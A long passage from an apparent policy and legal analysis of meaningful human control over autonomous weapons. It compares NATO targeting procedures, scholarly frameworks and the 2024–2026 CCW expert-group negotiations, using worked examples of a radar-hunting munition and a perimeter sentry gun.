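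In the second phase, intelligence staff have to show that the radar is a lawful target. They need to know what it does, roughly where it is, and what else in the region sends out a similar signal. They record their sources and put the village and the airport on the no-strike list, which names protected objects. NATO requires "positive identification" of a target's function and location. The radar's function is clear, but the staff can only place it within an area of 120 square kilometres. The validation board would therefore be approving a type of object in an area, which is a weaker finding than approval of a building at known coordinates.

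The staff may also pick up a signal that they cannot identify. Under NATO doctrine, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed not to contribute to military action if there is doubt about whether it does. The United States has entered a reservation to that passage, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption. Two allied officers could therefore disagree about whether the same uncertain signal means the attack has to stop.

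Next, planners work out whether the munition suits the task and how to limit it. Their main choice is the flight time. The chance that a search of *t* minutes overlaps a transmission is (*t* + 5)/30, for *t* up to 25. A 45-minute flight leaves 25 minutes for searching, so the munition would almost certainly pick up the radar. But in 45 minutes it could also fly 135 kilometres, and if its navigation failed it might reach the airport. In 30 minutes it could fly only 90 kilometres, or 100 with a tailwind of 20 kilometres an hour, which puts the airport out of reach. The shorter flight also cuts the search to ten minutes and the chance of picking up the radar to one in two.

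Planners could recover the lost chance by launching a second munition 15 minutes after the first, since the radar would almost certainly transmit during one of the two searches. They would then have to assess two possible strikes. If the first munition destroyed the radar, the second would dive on anything else in the area with a matching signal. A limit on the number of strikes, which only the ICRC's list includes, would affect this plan.

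Estimating civilian harm is also harder than for a fixed target, because the planners have to consider every place where the radar might stop. They exclude the village, with a margin of one kilometre. If the munition cannot accept an excluded zone inside its search area, Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* would have the planners reject it at this point, because a lawful attack would need a setting the weapon lacks.

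The planners also need the results of tests against civilian radars, but NATO notes that technical data on a weapon typically stays with the countries that use it and may not be available to every ally. Without these results, planners cannot estimate the risk to the airport and should not recommend the munition.

The joint force commander then compares the munition with the alternatives, such as an aircraft whose crew could look at the radar before firing, and judges whether the expected harm would be excessive. NATO requires this judgement for each target, even when the expected harm is within the level already approved. The record should include the flight limit, the excluded zone, the number of munitions and the reasons for the decision. This officer comes closest, of the people involved, to Kwik's deployer.

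The Modern War Institute objects that the law already requires the commander to make an informed decision, so listing this as an element of human control adds no value. Listing it may add nothing to the law, but placing it in the cycle shows what information has to reach the commander before the decision.

In the fifth phase, the component command checks whether anything has changed, for instance whether farm workers have arrived for the harvest. The crew enters the settings, compares them with the order and logs them with the launch time.

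At this stage, the munition changes the usual order of events. In NATO's sequence for dynamic targets, people find the target, fix its position, track it, give final approval and only then engage it. Tracking also lets them observe nearby civilians. With the munition, people give final approval before anything has found the radar, and nobody observes the civilians near it. Before launch, people therefore have to make every check that would normally come after the target is found, and those checks have to cover the whole area and the whole flight.

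After the attack, staff compare the time and place of the explosion with the crew's log and look for evidence of what the munition hit. If they cannot determine what it hit, they should hold back the next munition, because any mistake could happen again.

NATO assigns people tasks but not criteria of human control, so the placements in the following table are inferences from who does the relevant work.

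| Criterion | Phase | Person | The attack should stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome sought | 1 | Joint force commander | Nobody can say whether silencing the radar would be enough |
| Limits on types of target, including people | 1, applied in 3 | Joint force commander, then planners | The target profile could match something outside the limits |
| Understanding of the surroundings | 2, updated in 5 | Intelligence staff, then component commander | Nobody has looked for civilian radars, or the information on the fields is old |
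| Understanding of the weapon and its reliability | 3 | Planners | They lack test results for similar civilian signals |
| Predictability | 3 | Planners, using the intelligence staff's findings | They cannot say what the munition might hit |
| Limits on area and duration | 3 to 5 | Planners propose, commander approves, crew sets | The munition cannot accept the limits |
| Limit on the number of strikes | 4 | Joint force commander | The order allows two strikes but the assessment covers one |
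| Human judgement before force | 4 | Joint force commander | The expected harm is excessive, or another available weapon would cause less |
| Care and compliance with the law | All, with a last check in 5 | Everyone involved, finally the crew | The settings differ from the order |
| Intervention after launch | 5 | Operator, if there is a link | Circumstances are likely to change during the flight and nobody could cancel |
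| Accountability | All, tested in 6 | Whoever made each decision | A decision has no record or no named owner |
| Design that people can understand, and a human role in development | Before the cycle | Developers, testers and legal reviewers | The weapon has not passed review for this kind of use |

### Targets that appear at short notice

The radar attack was an example of what NATO calls deliberate targeting, in which staff know about a target in advance and have time to prepare. Dynamic targeting, which usually covers the current 24 hours, deals with targets that staff detect too late to prepare for in this way or did not expect at all. Staff must still develop, validate and prioritize unexpected targets. But in her post for the ICRC, Ekelhof says that pilots on such missions receive only the information they need to engage the target effectively, and may not know what type of target it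 is.

Suppose a second radar starts transmitting beside a main road at 14:00, and friendly aircraft will come within its range at 14:30. The munition needs 20 minutes to get there, so the staff have ten minutes to decide. They can prepare much of what they need beforehand, including the test results, the target profile, the crew's training and a standard limit on flight time. They cannot know in advance who will be on the road at 14:20, so it is sensible to have everything about the weapon ready and spend the ten minutes checking the area around the radar. If nobody can get a current picture of the road, the staff should not launch the munition, and the aircraft may have to turn back.

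NATO prepares for its most urgent targets in much the same way. Commanders have target sets approved in advance, a table that shows who may authorise an attack and how much civilian harm is allowed, and quick access to a legal adviser. NATO also accepts that such attacks may carry more risk.

The criteria therefore stay in the same order, but the work may no longer be divided among several people. One duty officer might have to validate the target, choose the weapon and approve the attack within a few minutes. Others would still exercise control through the rules they wrote earlier, as Ekelhof would point out. But the duty officer cannot learn from those rules that the intelligence on this particular radar is wrong, and might learn it from a second person.

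In a large war, attacks could normally have to be planned at short notice. Analysing an enemy's air defences as a system can take months, and Ekelhof reports that governments find it politically sensitive to do this for countries they are not fighting. NATO could therefore run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and then mostly react to events.

The cycle offers even less guidance for self-defence. Ekelhof leaves defensive systems out of her analysis because their users do not go through an elaborate targeting process.

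### Decisions made before the cycle

Kwik's criteria cover only operations, which suits commanders because they can't act on requirements meant for engineers. But the radar attack also depended on things that nobody in the six phases could change, such as whether the munition could be set to exclude a zone.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes the broader view. It summarises a series of three articles in the journal *International Law Studies*, one each on the developers, commanders and operators whose judgement shapes what a weapon does.

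Developers choose the training data, the type of machine learning and the design of the operator's screen. Unrepresentative data can cause a weapon to misidentify targets systematically, and a poor screen can overload operators or bias their decisions. The article concludes that lawyers should take part from the start of development, because otherwise engineers will in effect settle legal questions through technical choices.

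A commander depends heavily on these earlier stages, as testing shows. Suppose that testers play the munition 200 recordings of civilian radars and it matches none of them. They can conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is below about 1.5 per cent for radars like those recorded. If the airport's radar is of another type, the result does not apply to it. The planners therefore need to know what the testers tried, as well as how often the munition passed.

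According to Just Security, commanders set the area, time and permitted targets, and are responsible for training, maintenance and updates. They must understand the risks but do not need to write code, just as they do not need to know the physics of a bomb. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and terminate an attack if necessary. They are essential, according to the article, but in some ways have the least control of the three groups.

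Governments accepted part of this argument in 2019, when the GGE agreed that human responsibility should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle. Early decisions are better treated as conditions that a weapon must meet before a commander may consider it. A bad design or a failed legal review can rule out a weapon altogether. But even a good design cannot make a particular attack lawful, because no engineer knows who will be standing next to the radar. The commander must still judge each attack, and Kwik's framework can stay as it is for that stage.

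Information also has to pass between the stages in both directions. If the munition hits the wrong radar, the assessment in the sixth phase should reach the developers, who may have to change the target profile. NATO's assessments can already include recommendations to change a weapon system. Just Security adds that substantial changes may need a new legal review.

### Deveraux's rules for commanders

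Brennan Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a US Army War College monograph that does not represent official policy, focuses its proposal on the people who use the weapon. Deveraux argues that the Pentagon's directive explains in detail how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when they may use one. The directive does require weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but Deveraux finds most of its guidance on use too general. The word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the directive.

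In Deveraux's view, the debate has dwelt too much on what an operator can do after activation. The Pentagon should define human judgement across the whole engagement process, so that commanders know exactly what they must do before a launch. The monograph proposes four "pillars":

- *Certification*: trained and certified staff plan the mission.
- *Authority*: written rules state which level of command may release which weapon.
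- *Restrictions*: a planning checklist covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- *Accountability*: units report and investigate unintended attacks, possibly through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

Deveraux would have a division or a joint task force authorize the use of weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion authorize less controversial ones. If only the most senior officials could approve a launch, armies would rarely be able to use the weapons. Under this scheme, the crew in the radar example would need an order from a fairly high headquarters with certified planners on its staff.

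Deveraux considers the suppression of air defences the most straightforward mission for hunting weapons, since they can recognise a radar by its signal. But the mission also requires long flights and freedom to search large areas, which have worried the Pentagon before. Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that could hunt its own targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, especially on longer missions or over larger search areas.

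The checklist is useful because a commander can fail to complete it. Deveraux also makes a more general claim, that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. This is less helpful, because it puts every weapon under human control by definition and gives a commander no way to choose between a 30-minute flight and a 45-minute one. The checklist would at least make the commander set a limit, though Deveraux leaves the figure to each mission.

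Deveraux and Just Security agree that decisions before launch usually matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention. But Deveraux, following Work, holds that lawful planning by certified staff is enough to meet the standard of appropriate judgement, while Just Security also wants an operator who can observe the weapon and terminate an attack. The radar munition could meet Deveraux's standard, but because it has no link, an operator could not observe it or terminate its attack once it was in the air.

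Accountability would be the hardest of Deveraux's requirements to meet in the radar attack. Deveraux concedes that many strikes deep in enemy territory would go unobserved, and suggests follow-up surveillance and a digital system to track every active weapon. Without them, the staff might never learn that a munition had hit the airport, and nobody would investigate.

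## Other principles for ordering the criteria

Kwik built his framework from what people had already said about human control, so it includes each criterion because somebody proposed it. A government that wants to drop a criterion can fairly ask what difference dropping it would make. Three other groups of researchers first set out what human control is for, then derived their criteria from that.

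### Three jobs for a human

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a human role from each of three common arguments against autonomous weapons.

- Software makes mistakes that a competent soldier would easily notice. A person must therefore act as a fail-safe and keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.
- When an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, there may be nobody whom a court can convict. A person must therefore have a role that lets the law attribute responsibility to them.
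- Human dignity requires that a moral agent, and not a machine, take decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This applies to combatants too.

The criteria follow from the jobs the human has to do. To catch a machine's mistakes, a person must know what it is doing, so designers must present its data in a form that people can interpret, and the weapon must be able to show why it suggests a target. Operators need training in the weapon's limits and in resisting automation bias. Dignity, which Kwik left out of his framework, adds the criterion that a person must make the decision even where a machine could lawfully make it.

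To say how much a person must do in a given case, Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a scale from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), distinguishes five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
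3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt the scale. At their level 4, a supervisor can still override the program and abort the attack, but they do not mention a time limit. This is a significant change for a supervisor who has only four seconds to act.

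Under their strict default, every weapon must operate at level 1 or 2 unless states have agreed internationally on an exception. Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon does, where and how, and the "then" part names the level of control that is enough. For example, if a weapon only shoots down incoming rockets and shells, as Israel's Iron Dome does, then level 4 may be enough. Level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose at the planning stage, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm makes a weapon less predictable, which favours level 1 or 2. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, according to a longer paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019).

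A weapon at level 1 is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, and one at level 2 or 3 hardly is, since a person picks or approves each target. The default is therefore close to a ban on autonomous weapons, with negotiated exceptions. The radar-hunting munition would need an exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini do not offer, because its crew has no part in the attack after launch.

The main objection concerns level 3, and Sharkey had already supplied the evidence for it. He rates levels 3, 4 and 5 as unacceptable and accepts level 2 only if the operator really deliberates. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Sharkey thinks allowing only a short time to veto an attack is worse still, because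 it gives the operator no room to doubt and the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the legal presumption in favour of civilians. If he is right, an operator could work at level 3, as an exception allows, and still not act as a fail-safe.

Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that the level is only half of their requirement. Training and design must also ensure that the person's involvement is real, and their proposed treaty has separate parts for each. But they conceded in 2019 that it was technically difficult to make learning systems explain themselves, so this reply is weakest for those systems, which are the weapons that worry people most. They also hope that negotiable exceptions will win over governments that fear for their missile defences, but a government that wants loitering munitions has less reason to be won over.

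### Tracking and tracing

A person who has a severe phobia or has been brainwashed may cause an outcome without controlling it in the sense that makes people responsible. The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza explained such cases by requiring that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends both conditions to actions people carry out through machines.

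Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They define the second part with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take the fact that children are present at a target. A system tracks this fact if two statements are true:

- If children were there, the system would register them.
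- If no children were there, the system would not register any.

Both statements are about what would happen, so a good record is not enough to establish them. The tank classifier that Kwik describes fails this test because it relied on the weather. A classifier that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe also fails, because it told wolves from huskies without a mistake but relied on the snow behind the wolves.

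Registering the children is also not enough if the weapon then attacks anyway. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a 2026 paper on teams of people and robot swarms, calls the two halves of the condition world-tracking and reason-tracking.

"System" here includes the people, procedures and surroundings as well as the machine, so an army can improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists but may still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane. The same reasoning explains why so many lists include limits on where a weapon operates, since these limits remove the situations in which the weapon would fail to respond as its users want.

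The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Tracing fails, for example, if a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon because they have had too little training. The organisation has the knowledge and sense of responsibility it needs, but no single person has both. This is a difficulty for Ekelhof's idea of distributed control, since an army that divides the work among specialists may separate the knowledge from the sense of responsibility.

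Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Mark Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to ensure that control. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists six matters that a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, from its accuracy to whether the enemy could take control of its software. Generals who are required to consider all six may still be unable to do so.

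Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a war crime can satisfy both conditions. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the attack traces back to someone who understood it. They reply that control is necessary for acceptable use but does not guarantee it, and that in this case nobody would doubt who was guilty. That is a good answer to worries about an accountability gap, but it also means that a weapon reviewer would have to apply the law of war separately.

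*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter reading, in which the system must respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates its user. The war crime would then fail the test. But people would have to agree on which reasons are good before they could say whether a weapon was under control.

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that even then, the reasons may not point to a single action. Proportionality is a military example. Two conscientious commanders may expect the same civilian deaths and the same advantage from a strike and still disagree about whether to order it. An engineer who wants the weapon to track the relevant reasons then has no correct answer to build in. Kozlovski sees this as a gap to fill, not as grounds for abandoning the approach. One option would be to leave such decisions to a person.

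### Three kinds of measure

The 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC starts from the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. Human control consists of the measures that reduce it or compensate for it. With their help, the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and must still exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The measures are of three kinds:

- limits on the weapon's use, such as its types of target, area, duration and effects, together with fail-safe mechanisms
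- control of the environment, for instance with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones that keep civilians away
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off

The three kinds correspond closely to the three parts of context control in Kwik's framework. The joint report treats most of his other facets as conditions for the measures or goals of them. For example, users need to understand the weapon to choose the right limits, and those limits make its effects predictable.

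At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts tested the approach on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the target profile, the presence of civilians, the sensors and the communication links. No single combination of measures suited every case, but the authors concluded that nearly all foreseeable uses would need all three kinds of measure. When one kind is weak, the others must compensate. For example, if the enemy might jam the link to the operator, the weapon needs narrower limits on its targets and a fail-safe mechanism.

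Supervision also takes people. The report quotes a formula that Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke devised for the safe operation of robots:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people needed, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people, and ten such vehicles need 21. An army that wants autonomous weapons in order to save staff would save very little if it followed the formula.

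A critic could object that the scheme sorts measures without establishing how much of each is enough. Almost any deployment involves some limit, some attention to the surroundings and somebody at a screen, so a user could claim that these make a suitable combination. The authors respond that detailed technical criteria may be hard to write and even counterproductive. They recommend that states agree on limits for specific types of weapon and circumstances of use, which would remain valid as the technology changed. This is sensible advice for drafting a treaty, but it leaves negotiators to set the thresholds.

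The report's account of landmines shows why thresholds matter. Armies put fences and warning signs around minefields, but these did not keep civilians safe, and in 1997 states adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

### A sentry gun on a closed perimeter

An army installs a gun turret beside a staffed ammunition depot. The gun covers a strip of ground between two fences and cannot fire outside it. Both fences have warning signs, and nobody is allowed to enter the strip. The gun's sensors detect people by their heat and movement.

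The gun has three settings. On the first, a guard watching a camera feed must approve each shot. On the second, the gun fires after ten seconds unless the guard vetoes the shot. On the third, it fires without waiting for approval or a veto. One night, three people who all match the target profile climb the outer fence at different times: an enemy soldier with explosives, an enemy soldier who wants to surrender, and a teenager looking for scrap metal.

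The case is plausible. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the SGR-A1, a robot sentry on the southern side of the Korean demilitarised zone. According to SIPRI and the ICRC, the sentry guns in use in 2020 detected targets and then left the decision to fire to a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require at least level 3 for a weapon that targets people, even where there are no civilians, so that somebody can check whether the person has surrendered or is wounded. The first setting meets this requirement, but only once states have agreed on the exception. Until then, the guard would have to choose the targets. The third setting is level 5 and is never acceptable.

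Their position on the veto was less clear at first. One of their 2019 papers suggested level 4 for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles", and a staffed depot is such a site. But all the weapons they gave as examples shoot at missiles, rockets or shells, and they later limited the exception to defence against objects, which rules out the second setting. Sharkey would reject all three.

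The result under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's scheme depends less on the setting. If the guard can see raised hands on the screen and has time to react, then the guard, the camera and the gun together respond to a surrender, and the first setting passes the tracking test. But the guard may wrongly believe that the gun recognises surrender, and so approve shots after only a glance. If the manufacturer knows that the gun doesn't recognise surrender but feels no responsibility for how the army uses it, nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

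On the third setting, the gun shoots the teenager and both soldiers. Most armies would want to spare two of them, so the gun fails the tracking condition. A commander who wants everyone in the strip dead and knows that the gun will kill them would satisfy both conditions. The murderous commander's gun is therefore under meaningful human control, but the careless guard's is not. This result is less odd than it sounds, because it shows only that the commander is guilty.

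SIPRI and the ICRC count the fixed gun and the narrow strip as strong limits on use, and the fences and signs as control of the environment. But they doubt that these two kinds of measure can be enough when the targets are people, whose legal status can change at any moment. They think some form of supervision or direct remote control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, which excludes the third setting. The second could pass if ten seconds is long enough to recognise a surrender or a teenager. In the first setting, a guard who approves every shot without thinking would turn the gun into an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The ICRC's own 2021 rules are stricter than the joint report and would ban both the second and third settings.

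| Setting | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | SIPRI and the ICRC, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard must approve each shot | Yes, if states agree on an exception | Depends on what the guard sees and understands | Yes, if the guard really deliberates |
| Guard has ten seconds to veto | No | Depends on whether the guard can respond in time | Possibly, with strict limits |
| Gun fires without asking | No | No, unless the commander wants everyone shot | No |

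The schemes differ most clearly on the second setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude it as a type of control, however good the guard is. Under the other two schemes, somebody would have to test guards with realistic intruders and measure how often the guards stopped the gun in time. A rule about types of control is easier to enforce, but an army could comply with it by employing a guard who approves everything. Testing would identify that guard, but the tests would have to cover quiet nights and tired guards as well as alert ones.

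### Whether a new scheme means one more list

New schemes for ordering the criteria add to the number of lists. Sharkey's guidelines end with five conditions of his own, including full awareness of the target area, active mental participation in the attack and a means of stopping it quickly. Other people also produce lists when they try to apply a scheme's principles. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) converts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account into five measurable dimensions: understand, predict, audit, override and time. It takes the first three from tracking and tracing and the last two from Roff and Moyes, and it gives override the most weight. It also puts "understand" under tracking, whereas the original account makes a person's understanding of the system part of tracing.

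*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the term "meaningful human control." It draws on Eklund's comparison of earlier positions, defines meaningful human control as an operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene, and then objects that such control limits the system's autonomy. But Eklund's first element was context-control, which people can exercise entirely before launch, so part of the case for a new term rests on a narrow definition of meaningful human control.

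A principle can still make an existing list easier to use, because it gives a reason for each item, which counting how many lists share the item does not. Drafters who accept the three jobs Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control can ask which job a criterion serves, and drop it if it serves none. Drafters who follow SIPRI and the ICRC can treat a fence and a short operating time as partial substitutes, since both reduce the same uncertainty.

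This works only among people who accept the principle. A government that rejects the argument from dignity has no reason to insist that a moral agent decide each killing. It could accept the other two jobs and argue that a well-trained guard with a veto does both.

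## The list that governments negotiated, 2024 to 2026

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, had to find wording that no party to the CCW would block, whereas researchers who merge the lists can decide for themselves what to keep. A few governments could get an item dropped by objecting to it, no matter how many others had proposed it. An item could also stay because governments that disagreed could read its wording in different ways.

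### How the chair built the text

Governments made proposals at the group's first session in 2024 and in the months that followed. In den Bosch combined these with the group's earlier work in a single draft, which he presented at the second session that year. Diplomats call such a draft a rolling text because each round of talks starts from the previous round's revision. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later told diplomats preparing the Review Conference that working on a shared draft had moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

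Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a draft of 26 November 2024, revisions in March and May 2025, and two attempts that September to reword the section characterizing an autonomous weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) reports that 42 states were by then ready to negotiate from the draft. UNODA lists later rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September 2026, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

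Jonathan Kwik could keep linked control in his framework with a caveat, but the chair needed wording that both supporters and opponents of a live link could accept. The chair therefore sometimes joined both positions in one measure with "and/or".

### The five measures of December 2025

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the group's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its control section starts from a general requirement, that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law, in particular IHL. States should ensure this through measures that include the following:

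- **A.** A responsible chain of command and control operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and people give due regard to ethical considerations.
- **B.** Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
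- **C.** The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- **D.** People can deactivate the weapon in good time, and/or it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.
- **E.** The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects", to reduce the likely harm to civilians.

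The radar-hunting munition could satisfy all five measures. An officer assesses the possible strikes, planners limit the search area and flight time, the target profile is fixed, and the munition attacks only military radars. It has no link to its crew, but a self-destruct mechanism is enough under measure D. A government that considers a live link essential can point to the measure's wording on deactivation, and one that expects jamming can rely on the wording on self-destruction. The two are not equivalent, because self-destruction ends a search that has found nothing, while deactivation lets someone stop an attack after learning that it would be wrong.

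Measure E is ambiguous because the December text uses the term "military objects", which is not the term that IHL uses. Two governments could disagree about whether a bus full of soldiers, which is a military objective by use, is a military object. The ICRC cites the measure as an earlier version of its own rule that autonomous weapons may attack only military objectives by nature, but the December text contains neither "objectives" nor "by nature".

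Other sections of the draft add further criteria. They prohibit using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack as IHL requires. They call for legal reviews, realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces, and measures against biased data and automation bias. They also require states to ensure individual accountability and have ways to investigate incidents. All of this was provisional because, under the draft's opening note, there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole.

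Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch went through the December changes with observers, including campaign groups, at an online meeting in January.

### What the summer drafts removed and added

After another formal session in March, the chair issued a new rolling text on 5 June. He held consultations that month and then put the text unchanged into the draft report of 7 July, as he explained at the opening meeting on 31 August (transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

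The draft no longer contained measure E or the perimeter. In August the ICRC regretted that the draft had stopped limiting the weapons to military objectives by nature, and no equivalent rule replaced that limit. The draft kept only the general advice in measure B to limit types of target and geographical scope, which leaves each state to decide which targets to allow. Under measure B, a commander could permit attacks on pickup trucks in an empty desert, and also on buses in a town if the commander judged the limit sufficient.

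The July draft also added a requirement, in paragraph 39(c), for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapon's operation and functioning. None of these words appears in the December version. The ICRC considered these qualities essential to making human control meaningful, and linked them to the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

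The word "context-appropriate" was being dropped. Discussing the July draft, the ICRC referred simply to a requirement for human judgement and control, although the draft still mentioned an appropriate level of both. On 11 August the chair circulated suggestions that dropped the reference to a level and put the factors that people should consider, such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, in a separate paragraph. The United States, which had long objected to "context-appropriate", told the group on 1 September that it saw this paragraph as a chance to explain what other delegations had meant by the word. Cuba asked for the word to be restored, and Sweden recalled that the phrase had been a compromise for states that wanted "meaningful human control".

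Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of the reference to a level of control. It thought the level should always be the same, namely sufficient, and only the measures that achieve it should vary. This is stricter than the old adjective, "context-appropriate", which a government could have read as allowing very little control in some contexts.

### Control before judgement

The August suggestions also reversed the order of the main phrase, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, the chair explained that several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". In return, he offered a second sentence stating that human beings may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with applicable IHL.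 He described the two changes as a package.

In the new order, "human" applies grammatically only to "judgement", whereas before it could apply to both nouns. The United States welcomed the change because the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and because weapons have for decades contained automated controls that carry out human judgements. On this view, a timer that ends a munition's flight is a form of control, and it is lawful because a person chose the setting.

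Other delegations thought the new order conceded too much. Portugal feared that it could be read as allowing control without a human, although it noted that the second sentence did assign control to human beings. Egypt argued that judgement has to come first because people use it to decide what is lawful, then use control to carry out the decision. It warned that under the reverse order a weapon might qualify because of its technical controls, with human judgement as an afterthought. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, Bonnie Docherty recommended linking "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Germany also preferred the old order but considered the content of the paragraphs more important.

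New Zealand and the United States criticised the condition in the second sentence for opposite reasons. New Zealand feared that a state could satisfy it merely by finding that an attack would be legal, without keeping the weapon under any real control. The United States objected that existing law does not require a specific determination of compliance, and that making one is not always practically possible. It did accept that people must make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information they have at the time.

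Ireland proposed replacement text that would allow people to exercise control directly or indirectly. The text would state that this did not imply constant direct control. But people would have to keep the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use, and the capacity to act on that judgement throughout the operation. Ireland argued that a decision made before activation means less the longer the weapon operates, and it wanted to prevent that single decision from replacing human judgement indefinitely.

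The radar-hunting munition shows how much depended on the last few words. Under the chair's sentence, its crew exercises indirect control by setting the area and the flight time after assessing the likely effects. Under Ireland's, the crew would also need some way to act on its judgement during the flight, and it has none without a link to the munition. The preset flight time arguably puts into effect the judgement the crew made before launch, but not any judgement it forms afterwards. Germany liked most of the Irish proposal but suggested cutting the words about the whole operation, since they might imply constant oversight, which IHL does not require. Without those words, the munition could probably meet Ireland's standard.

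France also found parts of the Irish text promising, and Switzerland offered to study it as a basis for compromise. South Korea preferred to work from the chair's version because it needed more time to understand ideas such as retained capacity.

Czechia distinguished tasks that software could perform from decisions that people must make, which helps to explain what indirect control could mean. People might exercise judgement during legal review, testing or preparation, for example by defining the target profile and the limits on area and time. Software could then classify objects according to those definitions. But people would still have to assess when a category of target may lawfully be attacked and decide whether to use the weapon, and they could not delegate either task to another autonomous system.

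### Whether every measure is required

In December the draft introduced the measures with "States should ensure". The chair's August wording only listed items that the measures include, among others, without words such as "must" or "should".

Ireland wanted the introduction to use mandatory language, arguing that the text would do little more than restate IHL if the measures were only illustrative. Egypt noted that the new wording did not specify who had to carry out the measures. Türkiye, South Korea, Czechia and France regarded the measures as useful in some situations and unnecessary in others. The United States said the group could write either a long list from which each state picks what suits it, or a short list of measures that are always necessary. It preferred the long list, and doubted that the rules on modified parameters and deactivation were always necessary.

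This is again the difference between contributory and necessary criteria, and it affected which items could stay on the list. A government that can tolerate an item it dislikes on a list of examples is likely to resist the same item on a list of obligations, so making the list binding tends to shorten it.

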